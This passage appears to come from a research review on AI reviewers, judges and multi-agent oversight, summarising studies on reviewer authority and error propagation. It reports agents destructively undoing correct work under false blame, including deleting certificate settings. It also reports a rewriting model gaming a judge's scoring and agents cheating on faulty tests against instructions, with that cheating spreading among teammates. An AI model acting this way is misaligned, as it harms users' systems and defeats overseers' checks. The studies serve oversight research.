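Nobody appears to have repeated Ali's comparison on current frontier models, but several related tests suggest that unfounded criticism can still spoil good work. The closest is *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 recent models correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later fault. The models could not get the evidence that would have shown whether the work was to blame, so the right response was to leave it alone and ask for more information. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7, the highest of the 14, in 60%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that a website had no replacement for its security certificate but removed the certificate's settings anyway, which cut off the site's encrypted connections.

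The accuser in these tests had no formal power to replace anything, but the agents gave way anyway. People, by contrast, usually move only about 39% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. An AI reviewer that a company thinks of as an adviser may therefore have real authority over the agent it advises.

Mao and colleagues also tried a remedy much like Ali's evidence rule, instructing agents not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check. Across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed the command, cut it to 11.9%. But every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would have scored perfectly. The results therefore do not show how many real faults these remedies would leave in place.

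Even a mild challenge can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked only "Are you sure?", changed 4 of 20 correct answers to wrong ones, while some weaker models changed none. Twenty answers are too few to give a reliable rate. Criticizing the model's reasoning without saying the answer was wrong caused few such changes.

Even a low rate of spoiling good work can matter a great deal when most of the work is good. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about models that revise their own answers. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a revision repairs 30% of its wrong answers but spoils 2% of its right ones. The repairs add 1.5 percentage points and the spoiled answers subtract 1.9, so the revision lowers accuracy by 0.4 points. Skipping it would also have used less compute. *The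 Critic Can Hurt* (2026) tested the small model Llama-3.1-8B on automated machine learning and found that using no critic worked better than using several versions of an AI critic, including one that generated 40 responses.

The choice of reviewer can help catch errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This fits the evidence that different models share fewer mistakes. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. Song also found that the records of the same-model reviews lacked the models' original output, and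 discarded one set whose origin was doubtful.

It may also be unwise to have the reviewer make the repairs. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that models' false alarm rates fell by up to 11.5 percentage points after they had found and repaired errors in another piece of work. Their ability to tell good work from bad did not detectably improve, so they had apparently become more lenient rather than more accurate. A company that tracked only false alarms would mistake this change for an improvement.

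### Demoting an AI judge to adviser

An AI judge that makes occasional mistakes becomes more dangerous when another agent keeps trying to get higher scores from it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions, an AI judge helped score the results, and the system kept the highest-scoring instructions. Most of the work involved reviewing contracts and other legal documents.

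One early version was meant to make an AI judge of software quality agree more closely with human ratings from 1 to 5. The rewriting model replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring software then couldn't read the judge's answers and filled in a 3 for every rating. Since 3 was close to the human average, the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

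Wahi tried to fix the judge by rewriting its instructions, but after four rounds its exact agreement with the reference ratings had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same scoring guide, raised agreement to 51.9%. A model calibrated on human ratings had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people. Wahi concluded that a judge will follow a restriction on the form of its answer more reliably than advice about what to value, and that even an improved judge should not make the final decision.

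In the system Wahi now recommends, one agent diagnoses failures, another drafts a change and the judge grades it, but none of them can apply it. Software first checks the draft against fixed rules, such as a limit on the number of edits, and the judge cannot overrule a failed check. If the draft passes and the judge approves, the system applies the change and runs the tests again. It restores the old version if the results get worse.

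Wahi calls this demoting the judge from oracle to adviser. By the definitions used here, the judge has more power than an adviser because it can veto any change, though it can no longer approve one alone. A rejected draft goes back for revision up to three times, and then the system abandons it. This division of power is sensible when a rejection leaves a working version in place, since a mistaken veto then only means a missed improvement.

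Over roughly 50 rounds, the system stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the software checks and the judge's review but made the results worse. One cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge could only read a proposed change and could not see its effects, which the tests measured.

The 13 cases do not prove that the system made the right trade-off, because Wahi did not measure how many good changes it blocked. Some rejections were avoidable. For instance, the drafting agent's instructions allowed three new examples per change, but the software rejected any draft with more than one. Wahi also used only one family of models and test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and did not compare the system with one that lacked the checks.

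### Adding a check or adding another decision-maker

A reviewer restrains an agent only if the agent cannot act without the reviewer. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured this in three programming tools: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. They listed 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out the smallest groups of people and agents that could bring about each one. If any member of such a group is removed, the rest cannot produce the outcome.

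When Codex asks the user for approval, its main agent can produce 318 of the 599 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. In a different mode, an AI reviewer takes the user's place. With full access, the agent can produce all 599 alone. Full access therefore adds only two outcomes, but the agent no longer needs anyone else's consent for nearly half of the 599.

Turning on an AI reviewer in Gemini CLI had the opposite effect. In the tool's default mode, the reviewer raised the average number of participants needed for an outcome from 1.86 to 2.84 but left the number of possible outcomes at 552. Chen and colleagues call this authority separation.

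An extra agent can also duplicate an existing agent's power without adding a check on it, which has been called authority replication. The additional agents that Codex can start have the same permissions as the main one, so each can produce the same 318 outcomes alone. In OpenCode, even an agent assigned to explore existing code can produce all 537 outcomes available to the main agent.

Adding a reviewer who must also approve reduces false approvals, while adding a second reviewer who can approve alone increases them. Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy.

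To compare participants, Chen and colleagues give each one a score of 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, and 1/3 if it needs two. The average for Codex's main agent, when it has to ask the user, is

(318 + 279/2) / 599 ≈ 0.76.

With full access, the average score is 1. Starting a second agent with the same permissions leaves the first agent's score unchanged, but adding a reviewer whose approval is required lowers it. In the Gemini mode that asks for the fewest human approvals, turning on the AI reviewer reduced the main agent's score from 0.92 to 0.47.

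The score measures only whose consent an agent needs, so a reviewer that approves everything counts as much as a careful one. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most requests for permission. A company therefore needs a test like Chen's to find out whether a reviewer has a real veto, and a test like Ali's to find out whether the reviewer uses it well.

### How errors grow in longer chains

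In a longer chain, each agent builds on the work of the one before. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents can pass on and reinforce one another's errors, so individually safe agents may not be safe together.

Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each gets its step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chain then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Now suppose each step has a reviewer that repairs 80% of mistakes. If the reviewers spoil 1% of correct steps, each step comes out right about 98% of the time and the chain succeeds 82% of the time. But if they spoil 5%, the chain succeeds only 55% of the time, which is worse than with no reviewers. The reviewers help only if they spoil less than about 4.2% of correct steps, and those in Ali's first experiment spoiled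 far more.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT measured error growth in real agent systems. They tested 260 combinations of models (such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), tasks and team structures. They analysed the text that the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent as the baseline.

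| Structure | Estimated growth in errors | Share of tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 times | 53% |
| Several agents, with nobody comparing their answers | 17.2 times | 63% |
| Several agents that debate one another | 7.8 times | 52% |
| Several agents under a coordinator | 4.4 times | 54% |
| A coordinator, with direct contact between agents as well | 5.1 times | 55% |

Kim, Gu and colleagues put the growth in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, so the figures of 17.2 without a coordinator and 4.4 with one do not describe how many more tasks teams failed. The average failure rates in the table imply an increase of about 1.2 times for agents whose answers nobody compared, and almost no increase with a coordinator. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that their error measure did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features, such as efficiency.

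A coordinator that cross-checked the agents' work therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage from using a team, but on average the coordinated team did no better than one agent working alone and took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. Agents under a coordinator did much better than a single agent at financial analysis (63% success against 35%), where they could research separate questions at the same time. They did much worse at planning in the game Minecraft (28% against 57%), where each step depended on the last.

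The study's most robust finding was that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Today's models are well above that level on many tasks, so they may gain less from working in teams. On one set of web research tasks in the study, teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with the reverse. If that holds more widely, a company with a limited supply of its best model should use it for the workers rather than the coordinator.

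More capable models may not correct one another more often. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that large models reach near-total agreement and rarely correct earlier errors, while small models stay more independent. This is partly because large models give more persuasive reasons for their mistakes. Song describes the same problem in an earlier pilot, where reviewers who could see previous reviewers' conclusions simply confirmed them. Hiding earlier verdicts from later reviewers is a simple precaution.

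### When rejected work still spreads

Agents also learn from one another outside the formal review. Ali notes that the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in developed their own conventions for holds and vetoes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how one agent's cheating affects others. The agents in the study had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test failed every correct program. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test.

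GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, so acceptance seems to have worked partly as permission. But the cheat also showed the other agents a method that worked, and the reversal did not remove that information.

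Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated too. In a similar team where the record was empty, 4 of 68 had cheated.

The reviewer's veto had some value, because a reviewer that caught the new cheats as reliably as the old ones would probably approve none of the 59. But the team would still have 59 fewer honest attempts at the problem and would depend on the reviewer staying that accurate. A 20% approval rate for cheats would let about 12 through. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, though nobody appears to have tested this, and it would also keep agents from learning from honest mistakes.

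Telling agents how the decision will be made can lead them to cheat. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Under designs like Ali's evidence rule, agents may likewise learn to satisfy a known check without doing what it was meant to ensure. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it has also passed hidden tests.

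Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had made its decision. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% cheated if it showed that the system had. In a separate experiment with one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Placement also mattered. When an honest agent left its note in the shared record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

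Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first effects appeared, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where they posted warnings. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

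The effect also depends on the model. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not be true of Claude models in general, because an earlier study that Vaid cites found Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiment with the AI reviewer used only GPT-5.6 Luna, as both worker and reviewer, so it is not known whether rejected cheats would spread as easily among other models.
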